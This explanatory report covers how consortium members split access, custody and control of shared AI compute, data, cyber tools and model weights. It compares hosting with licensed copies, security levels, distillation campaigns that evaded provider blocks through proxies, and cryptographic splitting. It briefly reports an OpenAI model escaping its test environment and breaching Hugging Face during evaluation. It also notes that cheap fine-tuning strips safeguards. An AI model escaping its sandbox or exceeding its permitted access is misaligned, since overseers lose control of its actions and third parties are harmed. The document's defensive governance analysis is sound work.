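# Dividing Access, Custody and Control of AI Components Among Consortium Members

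## What access, custody and control mean when AI components are shared

Few organisations own every part of the AI system they use. A company may train a model, rent chips abroad to run it, and sell its use to hospitals or ministries whose data the model needs. When several organisations or states contribute parts of one AI system and share its use, they form a consortium, whether or not they set up a common legal body. The running system is a shared deployment. The members have to settle who may use each part, who holds it and who decides what happens to it, because settling one of these questions leaves the others open.

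Consortia come in three main kinds. In commercial supply, companies combine chips, models, data services and security into a package for a customer, as the US AI export programme encourages. In a multinational project, several states pay for a system and own it together. In a restricted-access programme, a developer lets chosen organisations use a model it considers too dangerous for general release.

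### The four kinds of component

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house them. Supply is tight and concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put NVIDIA's share of the market for designing data-centre AI chips above 90%. Developers do most of their work on rented chips, which they reach over a network, so whoever runs the data centre can stop the work of everybody who depends on it.

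Training data are the examples a model learns from, which for a medical model might be scans, notes and test results. A leak can expose patients' information, help a competitor replicate a product, or damage the trust between patients and hospitals. Sherman (2025) warns in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time (training data around 2017, model weights more recently) and leave the others poorly protected.

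Cyber tools are programs that find and exploit flaws in software, and the strongest are now AI models. Anthropic used its restricted model Mythos to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). An attacker could use the same ability to exploit the flaws it finds. OpenAI argues that such models help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, but it made that argument while explaining how its own technology had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

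Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them in readable form can run and modify the model. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory, a thief could reuse, retrain or sell a stolen model at almost no further cost. Models in daily use are exposed for long periods, often on rented chips in shared data centres, and the same weights serve millions of requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that stolen weights could carry the safety risks of an openly released model without any of the mitigations. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked hardware protection for weights, code and data in use fourth in importance among all AI security priorities, and a tamper-resistant module for weights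 eighth.

These categories overlap a little. A model that can find software flaws is also a set of weights, so its owner has to worry both that someone will copy it and that someone with a valid account will use it to attack a power grid.

### Access, custody and control

Access is the ability to use a component, for example by sending queries to a model, without necessarily holding it. Custody is holding the component, physically or digitally, whether or not the holder can read or use it. Control is the power to decide who may use, change, copy, move or shut down the component. Usage varies in the literature. For example, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses "access" more broadly to include studying a model's internals and obtaining relevant data, some of which would count as custody under the definitions above.

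Someone who uses a model through an API, a network service that keeps the weights on the provider's machines, has access without custody. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) says that an API preserves the developer's control but forces users to expose private data to the service. Hugging Face ran into another drawback when it investigated the OpenAI breach in July 2026. Safeguards on commercial models usually block the queries that forensic work requires, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). So the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly released weights, on its own machines. This also kept the attacker data, and the credentials in them, inside its environment, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

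A data centre that stores encrypted weights without the key has custody without access. This separation is harder to maintain when the model runs, because the machine has to decrypt the weights. An operator with full privileges on the server could then read them, unless the chip provides a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that hides code and data from the operator.

A licensor can have control without custody. The model sits on the licensee's machines, but under the licence only the licensor can decide whether to copy it, change it or end its use. The strength of this control depends on how the licensor can enforce it. A licensor who can withhold a decryption key has more control than one who can only sue.

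US law already uses these distinctions. Procedural rules require parties to produce evidence in their "possession, custody, or control", and the CLOUD Act of 2018 applies the phrase to the customer records of communications and computing providers, wherever the records are stored. *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) reviews how courts interpret it. Parties rarely litigate custody, which a party either has or lacks. Control comes in degrees and can rest on the legal right to the data or the day-to-day ability to get them. If a party has complete control of either kind, a court will most likely order production. Storing data for someone else can also create an obligation to produce them. A federal court in Alaska found that a contractor running a database for the state had possession and custody of it and might have to produce the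 contents. A consortium member that stores the other members' records may therefore receive the subpoena for them.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf and instructions. The European Data Protection Board explains in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) that a controller need not have access to the data. These roles depend more on what a party does than on what its contract says, so a processor that starts to set its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing and may face sanctions for it. Hemmings and colleagues stress that being a controller differs from having "control" under the CLOUD Act, so in a consortium with European and US members, who controls a dataset may differ under the two laws.

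As in the American cases, control requires both the right to decide and the means to enforce the decision, and different parties can hold them. Governments that want AI infrastructure on their own soil can easily overlook this. India's data-centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both treat domestic hosting as a protection for national or European interests. Yet *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, cautions that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control its infrastructure or data.

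### An invented consortium of four

Suppose four organisations build a system together. A model developer supplies a general-purpose model. A data-centre operator in another country supplies the chips that run it and stores an encrypted copy of the weights. A hospital network uses the model to read scans and notes, and lets the developer train on its patient records, which stay on the hospital's own servers. A national cyber agency uses the model to study attacks on hospitals. It also contributes a flaw-finding tool, which it runs on its own machines. A few named engineers at the developer and the operator may use this tool to test the shared deployment.

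| Component | Access | Custody | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operator; developer, to run the model; hospital and agency, only through the model | Operator | Operator, within its contract with the others |
| Training data | Hospital; developer's training software, for agreed purposes | Hospital | Hospital, within data protection law |
| Cyber tools | Agency; named engineers at the developer and the operator | Agency | Agency |
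| Model weights | Developer; hospital and agency, through queries | Developer (original); operator (encrypted copy) | Developer, which holds the key |

The right-hand column leaves out some ways these powers can conflict. The developer decides who may use the weights, but the operator can cut the power regardless of the contract. The hospital decides what the training software may do with its records, but the developer wrote the software. Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point use the term "mixed-trust environments" for settings like this, where organisations deploy AI across several access and control regimes and nobody sees all of the evidence. In *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues observe that leaders may have to answer for a deployment without direct access to the technical records that would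 justify it. The hospital's board is in that position, because it answers to patients for the system while a foreign company holds the logs.

### Leakage and misuse

Leakage occurs when a component, or something equivalent to it, reaches a party that should not have it. Misuse is harmful or forbidden use by a party with access, whether that access was granted or stolen.

Outsiders can cause either leakage or misuse. If criminals break into the operator's storage, copy the weights and steal the key, they have caused a leak. If they instead steal a nurse's password and have the model draft fraudulent insurance claims, the weights stay where they were and the harm is misuse. Members who break the rules can also cause both. The developer's staff might keep copies of patient records that their software had permission only to train on, which is leakage. An engineer with an approved account on the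 agency's flaw-finding tool might use it on a competitor's network, which is misuse. Encrypting stored files helps against criminals who break into storage, but not against the engineer, whose account works as the agency set it up.

Restricting a model to member organizations may not keep outsiders out. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but members of a private Discord chat reportedly gained access on the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using previously leaked information about the company's practices. Anthropic found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Public accounts therefore describe forbidden use through stolen access, with no sign that the weights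 were moved, and the group reportedly launched no attacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, called the breach nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. If he is right, a consortium with only four members should still count its account holders, including contractors, before assuming that few people have access.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft of the weights themselves as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a victim may not notice that the weights were copied or may prefer not to disclose it.

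A model's abilities can also leak without anyone copying its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three other laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies issued an advisory on such campaigns. It named six Chinese companies and, as MeriTalk reported, described the extraction of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. These are accusations by the affected company and its government, and the number of exchanges does not show how much ability the other models gained. Still, a consortium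 cannot treat API access as safe merely because no files are transferred.

### What members can take back

The four components differ most in what happens after a mistake. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates compute high on both detectability (how easily others can spot it) and excludability (how easily someone can keep others from using it). It rates data and trained models low on detectability and medium on excludability. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the physical reasons for them are sound. A chip is in one place at a time and needs power, so its operator can find it and switch it off. Weights and records are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals untouched, and the owner cannot recall the copies. A stolen model is also very hard to find, because a single copy runs on fairly little hardware.

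That is a reason to hold few copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining a model's weights to a few physical sites whose security another party can check, and warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Chips also present some difficulty, since Reuel and colleagues list verifying a chip's location and enforcing limits on its use as open problems. The operator in the example knows where its chips are, but its three partners abroad may have to send someone to check.

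Access falls between the two, because a member can cancel an account in minutes but can't undo its earlier use. A rival that has trained on a model's answers keeps what its own model learned. If the hospital leaves the consortium, it can stop further training at once, but the weights retain what they absorbed from its patients' records. Reuel and colleagues also list the problem of making a model reliably forget.

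An engineer who loses an account on the agency's cyber tool still knows which flaws it found and can exploit them until somebody repairs the software. Unlike with weights and records, the members have a remedy, because knowledge of a flaw is worth very little once the vendor has patched it and users have installed the update.

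## Which members may hold a copy of the model weights

Nobody can recall a copied file, so a consortium has to decide who gets the weights before sharing them. One host can keep them and let the other members send queries through an API. The consortium can instead give a readable copy to one licensed organisation in each member state, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Each option gives away more custody than the last, along with several other powers, including fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples.

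| | Central hosting | Licensed copies | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fine-tune | Host; members, if the host offers it | Host and every licensee | Anyone with the hardware |
| Who can remove safeguards | Host; sometimes members who can fine-tune | Host and every licensee | Anyone with the hardware |
| Who can audit use | Host | Each licensee, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy |
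| Who can cut others off | Host, at any time | Each licensee, for its own users; host, only from later versions | Nobody |

The main advantage of a central host is that every query passes through its machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind would use that position against misuse. Classifiers would estimate how likely a request is to cause harm, only vetted users would have access to the most dangerous models, and few employees would be able to access the weights on their own.

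Fine-tuning complicates this, and members will often want it, for example so that a hospital's model knows the hospital's terminology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten malicious examples through OpenAI's API, for under $0.20, compromised its safeguards. That model is old, and a host can screen training files and retest the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. If the host skips those checks, members may be able to remove the safeguards without holding a copy of the weights.

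A licensee doesn't need the host's permission for any of this, and the host learns only what the licensee reports. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that releasing weights widely makes misuse harder to monitor than providing API access does, but that wide release helps protect data in fields like healthcare and finance.

Some arrangements fall between full access to the weights and none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the riskier models, and giving others a sandbox where they can experiment without access to the raw weights. A consortium can also give members encrypted copies, or give each member only part of the weights.

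### Belfield's two options for a jointly trained model

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers who could hold the weights of a model that the United States, its allies and private companies would train together. In Option 1, users in all the participating countries query the model through an API that the project runs. Belfield's security reasons for this option are that it lowers the chance that thieves take the weights or that users misuse the model.

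In Option 2, the project transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. That company or agency can fine-tune the model for local purposes and offer API access in that country. Belfield's reasons for this option are that states and companies may want the weights themselves, and that running the model in several places could be more efficient and give users faster answers.

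The efficiency argument supports putting copies in several places, but this doesn't require letting several parties read them, because a host could store copies on rented machines abroad and keep the decryption keys. The case for Option 2 therefore rests mostly on members wanting their own copy of the weights.

Option 2 is less safe than Belfield's comparison with nuclear fuel suggests. Belfield likens it to a central plant that makes low-enriched uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors check that the stations don't divert fuel, and an international AI agency could likewise check that licensees don't copy the model or fine-tune it into something dangerous. But inspectors can detect diverted fuel by measuring how much is left, whereas copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged. Low-enriched uranium also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while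 making a model dangerous may take only a cheap fine-tuning run.

### Whether giving away a readable copy gives away control

The main argument against licensed copies goes like this:

1. Whoever holds the weights in readable form can run, copy and change the model without anyone's permission.
2. The holder can remove the model's safeguards cheaply.
3. Other members can't see what the holder does on its own machines.
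4. Other members can't take the copy back, or confirm that the holder has deleted it.

C: Therefore, a member that hands over a readable copy no longer decides who may use, change, copy or shut down the model.

The first premise holds for anyone with enough hardware. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2024 that running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Good evidence also supports the second premise. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes, and that techniques meant to prevent this remain insufficient.

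Contractual limits on how members use the weights offer more protection with commercial members than with states. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its open-weight models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work, which Özcan and colleagues take as a sign that such terms protect little. That conclusion is too strong for commercial members, because Meta had published its weights, whereas a developer can sue a known licensee with assets or refuse it the next model. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more useful. The conclusion is about right for states, since a government that wants its national licensee to break the terms can probably make it do so.

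Watermarks are hidden marks that help trace a model's output to its source after misuse. Gomes says they make misuse less anonymous, but does not claim they prevent it. A consortium could also mark each licensee's copy differently, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the licensee that lost it. Özcan and colleagues caution that people can still circumvent current techniques, and a licensee that can retrain the model has ample opportunity to try.

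Security audits mostly help against outsiders. An auditor can confirm that a licensee keeps the weights on a few monitored machines, but can't confirm that nobody made a copy last year. Audits also have to work at every site. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten licensees has an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A real attacker would do better than chance by picking the weakest site. RAND similarly argues that, within one organisation, good security around the main copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists.

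A weaker version of the argument still holds. A developer that gives away a readable copy of the weights keeps the legal right to make decisions about it but loses most of the means to enforce them. It should probably hand over a copy only if it would be content for the recipient to keep it after a change of government or owner.

### Central hosting leaks too

Keeping every copy of the weights with one host doesn't prevent distillation, which is training another model on the original model's outputs. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation.

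The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports what the agencies say each firm targeted. They accuse DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. They say Moonshot drew millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen. They also say MiniMax targeted the models' reasoning, StepFun targeted their reasoning and coding abilities, and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies describe the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of alleging that Beijing directed them.

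American providers restrict use by location, so the companies allegedly went through intermediaries. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a grey market of proxies, along with requests sent through cloud platforms and resellers to hide their origin. Some resellers remove data that would identify the customer. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. The companies also prompted models to explain the reasoning behind their answers, because the reasoning makes better training material than the answer alone.

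The agencies think distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones while spending less. In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House had said a little more cautiously that the resulting models "appear to match" American capabilities at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September. In the translation published in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that distil Chinese models. The ministry objected to the geographic restrictions in American terms of use and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation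 as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

Much of this reply is compatible with the American account. Distillation is common, and the ministry is right that American developers use it too. But learning from a model whose owner has released it for reuse is different from opening fraudulent accounts to evade an owner's terms, and the ministry mentions neither the accounts nor the proxies in its statement. The two governments disagree partly about whether those terms deserve respect. Consortium members could have the same disagreement, so they should state in their agreement whether members may train other models on the shared model's answers.

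A host can make distillation harder by limiting the number of queries from the same credentials, as RAND recommends, although an attacker with thousands of accounts can spread queries across them. A consortium can limit distillation more easily than a public service because it knows its members and can give each a quota. This advantage shrinks if a member resells access at home, since the host then sees one large customer with unknown users behind it, much as with a commercial reseller.

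Restricting custody of the weights also does not protect the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on some of these insights in a short conversation. Members that send engineers to help train the model will learn much of this know-how, whether or not they hold a copy of the weights.

### What members without a copy give up

A member that relies on the host's API can lose access suddenly, as some foreign users did in June 2026. The host might go bankrupt, raise its prices, or obey an order from its own government. A contract may entitle the member to compensation, but a hospital that uses the model to read scans would still need a working model the same day.

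The other problem is that a member with only API access can test the model's answers but can't examine its weights or easily tell whether the host has changed it. In the September advisory, the agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The Next Web notes that the suspects would not be told, so a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A hospital that sends thousands of similar queries a day could plausibly look like a distiller. A consortium that adopts this defence should exempt medical and other safety-critical uses, or at least require the host to tell members when it applies.

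A local copy solves both problems if the member has somewhere to run it. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the graphics chips that AI uses. Elsewhere, organisations have to choose between running small models on ordinary servers and sending their data to a foreign provider. Gomes argues that openly released weights are one of the few ways these organisations can get AI capacity of their own.

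Gomes also argues that restriction can itself reduce safety. If people can't get a capable model through a monitored channel, they may turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation. Regulators then see less of what people do with AI, while the risk stays about the same. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and an American prosecution over at least $160 million worth of smuggled chips.

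This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restricting weights does more harm than good, because the survey covers office workers and the smuggling involves hardware. Gomes's preferred alternative, open weights with safeguards built into the chips, also depends on checks that older chips can't perform.

Still, the displacement argument is somewhat persuasive inside a consortium, where a member that can't get a copy may use another model. Hugging Face did roughly this when commercial safeguards hindered its breach investigation. It turned to GLM 5.2, a model from Z.AI, which is one of the six companies in the advisory.

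How much the consortium gains by refusing members a copy of the weights depends on what other models they can get. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the lag is still about that long, withholding weights gives the consortium a limited period of exclusivity. It could keep its newest model with one host and license copies of older ones to members once anyone can download an equivalent. Members would then have a fallback if the host cut them off, and the developer would give up fairly little.

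### A minimum security level as a condition of custody

Members that want to license copies of a stronger model need a way to decide who can be trusted to keep one safe. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
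| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
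| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND based these security levels on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a lot about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a consortium would have to turn them into rules an auditor can check.

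Setting the minimum is difficult because few organisations could meet a demanding one. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met SL3, and RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements that should allow leading developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

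Beyond its cost, their draft would require each system with direct access to the weights to sit inside a single facility, and large transfers between facilities to travel on encrypted physical media. Several members could each build such a facility, but they would need to start years ahead. The draft also cuts the whole network off from the outside, so partners couldn't reach the model through an ordinary internet API and would have to work from approved sites on the same network. At this level, even central hosting would therefore no longer be a cheap way to give everyone access.

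A sensible minimum would require each licensee to protect its copy at least as well as the developer protects its own, since a thief will target the weaker one. But RAND's levels address theft, and a licensee that is secure against foreign hackers can still misuse the model itself. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations on their own soil, and certifying a licensee's building gives little indication of what its government might demand.

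Somebody also has to do the certifying. In the SL5 draft, an organisation's own security chief or site manager approves the facility, which is unlikely to satisfy its partners. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare three stricter arrangements for the United States:

- **A legal mandate.** Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet a standard. A new institute in the Commerce Department inspects them, and can impose penalties or suspend their operations.
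- **A purchasing condition.** The federal government authorises developers for its own use after a third party has assessed them, and can withdraw the authorisation.
- **An industry certificate.** A consortium of companies agrees on the rules, outside auditors check compliance, and the consortium can publicly strike off members that fail.

Mitch and colleagues expect the legal mandate to achieve the most security at the highest cost to industry. They expect the industry certificate to have weaker standards because companies can decline to join. They also consider voluntary cooperation with government, but that produces no certificate that custody could depend on.

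States that share a model have no common legislature, so the closest fit is probably the purchasing condition, under which a member would receive weights only after its facility had passed an inspection by an assessor the other members accept. Members would find staff vetting the hardest part to agree on. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and a member state may not want foreigners checking its officials' backgrounds.

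Enforcement is also a problem, because a consortium that decertifies a licensee doesn't get the weights back, whereas a government that withdraws a supplier's authorisation can stop buying from it. The assessment therefore has to come before the transfer. Afterwards, the consortium's strongest penalty is usually to withhold the next version. It would have more leverage if the licensee's copy were encrypted or incomplete, because it could withhold the key or the missing part.

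## Dividing a model so that no member can run it alone

A consortium can build that leverage into the model itself by ensuring that no member ever holds all of it. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) calls this goal shared model governance, in which several parties hold a model together and must all consent to every training step and every answer. A looser version needs the consent of only a set number of parties, such as any two out of three. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) compares such arrangements to a safe-deposit box with several keys and suggests them for especially sensitive models, which researchers could then use only when several parties approve.

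Each member consents to running the model by supplying part of the computation, and can refuse by withholding that part, without having to go to court. How well this works depends on what the other members can do with the parts they hold. Cryptography can make each part useless on its own, but it slows the model enormously. Giving each member some of the model's layers slows it much less, but each layer is a working piece of the model, and a member with enough money may be able to train replacements for the layers it lacks.

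### Sharing a secret among three members

Secret sharing splits a number among several holders so that any group of a set size can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose three members want to share the secret 7 so that any two can recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, so the members' shares are 10, 2 and 5.

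Members 1 and 2 can now find the secret. The slope of the line between their points is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They subtract the slope from member 1's value to get the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Member 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with exactly one slope, so member 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share. To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line.

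A consortium could share the key to an encrypted copy of the weights in this way, though real keys are far larger numbers. This protects the model only in storage. Once two members combine their shares to start the model, the machine that runs it has to decrypt the weights, and its operator no longer needs anyone's consent to use them. Key sharing therefore suits a backup copy better than a model in daily use, unless the machine has a trusted execution environment, which is also the cheapest route to joint control.

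### Computing without putting the secret together

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids this problem because the parties calculate with their shares and never reassemble the inputs. Addition is easy. Suppose the three members also share the secret 2, along the line 2 + 5x, which gives them 7, 1 and 6. Each member adds its two shares, giving 6, 3 and 0, which are points on the line 9 + 8x. Any two members can then recover the sum, 9, from the new shares alone. Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a curve, and the members have to exchange messages to get back to a line. A language model does billions of multiplications for each token it produces. It also uses functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and each of these functions takes several rounds of messages.

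Homomorphic encryption replaces most of the messages with computation. It encrypts numbers so that a machine can add and multiply them without decrypting them. One host could train or run a model whose weights it can't read, while the members split the decryption key among themselves. But encrypted numbers take up much more space than ordinary ones, and they can be multiplied only a limited number of times in a row before the host has to refresh them in a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping.

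In 2018 Martic and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at more than 1,000 times in both computation and memory. They put the overhead of multi-party computation (MPC) at more than 24 times in computation, plus over 16 bytes of traffic for each multiplication of two 16-bit numbers. They ruled out both methods for training large networks.

Those figures are out of date. Researchers have since run language models under both methods, though the models run slowly. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that protect transformers, the type of network behind language models. The largest model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record unbroken since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. The table gives the paper's figures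 for four systems, with projections for a model of 70 billion parameters.

| System | Method | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | MPC between two parties, with a helper that supplies keys | 23–38 seconds, without setup | About 2 minutes |
| PUMA | MPC among three parties | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Both methods, two parties | About 14 minutes | About 2.3 hours |
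| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | About 28 minutes | About 4 hours |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token, so the overhead is between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold. The rows can't be ranked fairly because each team used its own hardware and security assumptions. Das and colleagues found that published results allow a direct comparison for only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems. SIGMA's time also excludes delivering the keys for each query, which total 255 to 419 gigabytes and would grow to about 1.4 terabytes for the larger model.

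At PUMA's speed, a 500-token report on a scan would take almost 23 hours, while a one-token "yes" or "no" would take under three minutes. A consortium could therefore use MPC today for rare, short answers from a fairly small model, but not to run a chatbot.

Even these figures are probably optimistic for a consortium. Of the 62 systems, 49 protect both the user's input and the model, but protecting the model usually means hiding the server's weights from the user. A consortium needs to hide them from the members that run the servers, and multiplying by weights adds more overhead when the weights are also secret-shared. Adding parties also slows inference. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that the time to run one very small network under MPC rose from about 72 milliseconds with two parties to 158 with four, before any network delay. Finally, 55 of the 62 systems assume that parties follow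 the protocol and only try to learn what they shouldn't. Protecting against members that break the protocol adds considerably more overhead.

The newest results on homomorphic encryption have the same limitation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an encrypted 128-token prompt through Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides published code that runs all 32 layers of the same model on one H100. These are large improvements on what was possible in 2018, but they protect only the prompt. In TurboFHE the server holds the weights in readable form. A hospital could use the method to keep patient notes from the host, but the host could still run the model alone.

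### Splitting the model by layers

Martic and colleagues proposed model splitting as a way around these costs. Each party holds different layers of the network, and the parties pass intermediate results, called activations, from one to the next. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others. A training step goes like this:

1. Alice runs the input through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting activations to Bob.
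3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the output with the correct answer and works backwards to find how his weights should change.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which tell her how her layer's output should have differed.
5. Alice uses them to work out the changes to her own weights.

They need only the forward half of this to answer a query, and neither can answer one without the other. Because the numbers aren't encrypted, the only real overhead is sending activations back and forth.

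That slowdown isn't trivial over the internet. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, ran Llama 3.1 8B at about 40 tokens per second on one machine. When they kept the first and last layers with the model's owner and divided the rest between two groups of three servers, the speed fell to about one token per second or less. Each group had three servers so that they could check each other's work. This speed is slow for a chatbot but still more than a hundred times faster than PUMA.

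Splitting is much weaker than MPC, though, because each party holds real weights. Suppose Alice and Bob fall out, and Bob wants to run the model alone. He can put a layer of random weights where Alice's used to be and train until the model works again. Martic and colleagues call this model completion. They assume a strong attacker, one who has all the training data and everything else except the missing weights, and they measure how hard the attack is as follows:

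hardness(α) = lowest expected value of C′(α) / C(α), over all available retraining methods

Here C(α) is the number of training steps the original run needed to reach a given level of performance, and C′(α) is the number the attacker needs to reach the same level. At α = 1 the attacker has to match the original model's best performance, and at α = 0.9 it has to achieve nine tenths of the improvement from an untrained network to that best performance. If the original run took 100,000 steps and the attacker needs 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. It can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always start from scratch.

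Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three programs that learn to play video games. They then reset one layer or block of layers in each network and retrained it. The image classifiers needed about 35% to 44% of the original training steps to recover their full performance, whichever part had been reset.

Recovering lower levels of performance often took far fewer steps. ResNet50 got back to the 0.9 level in 2% to 15% of the steps it had first taken to get there. This matters a lot for security because a member that leaves a consortium may accept a slightly worse model that it doesn't have to share.

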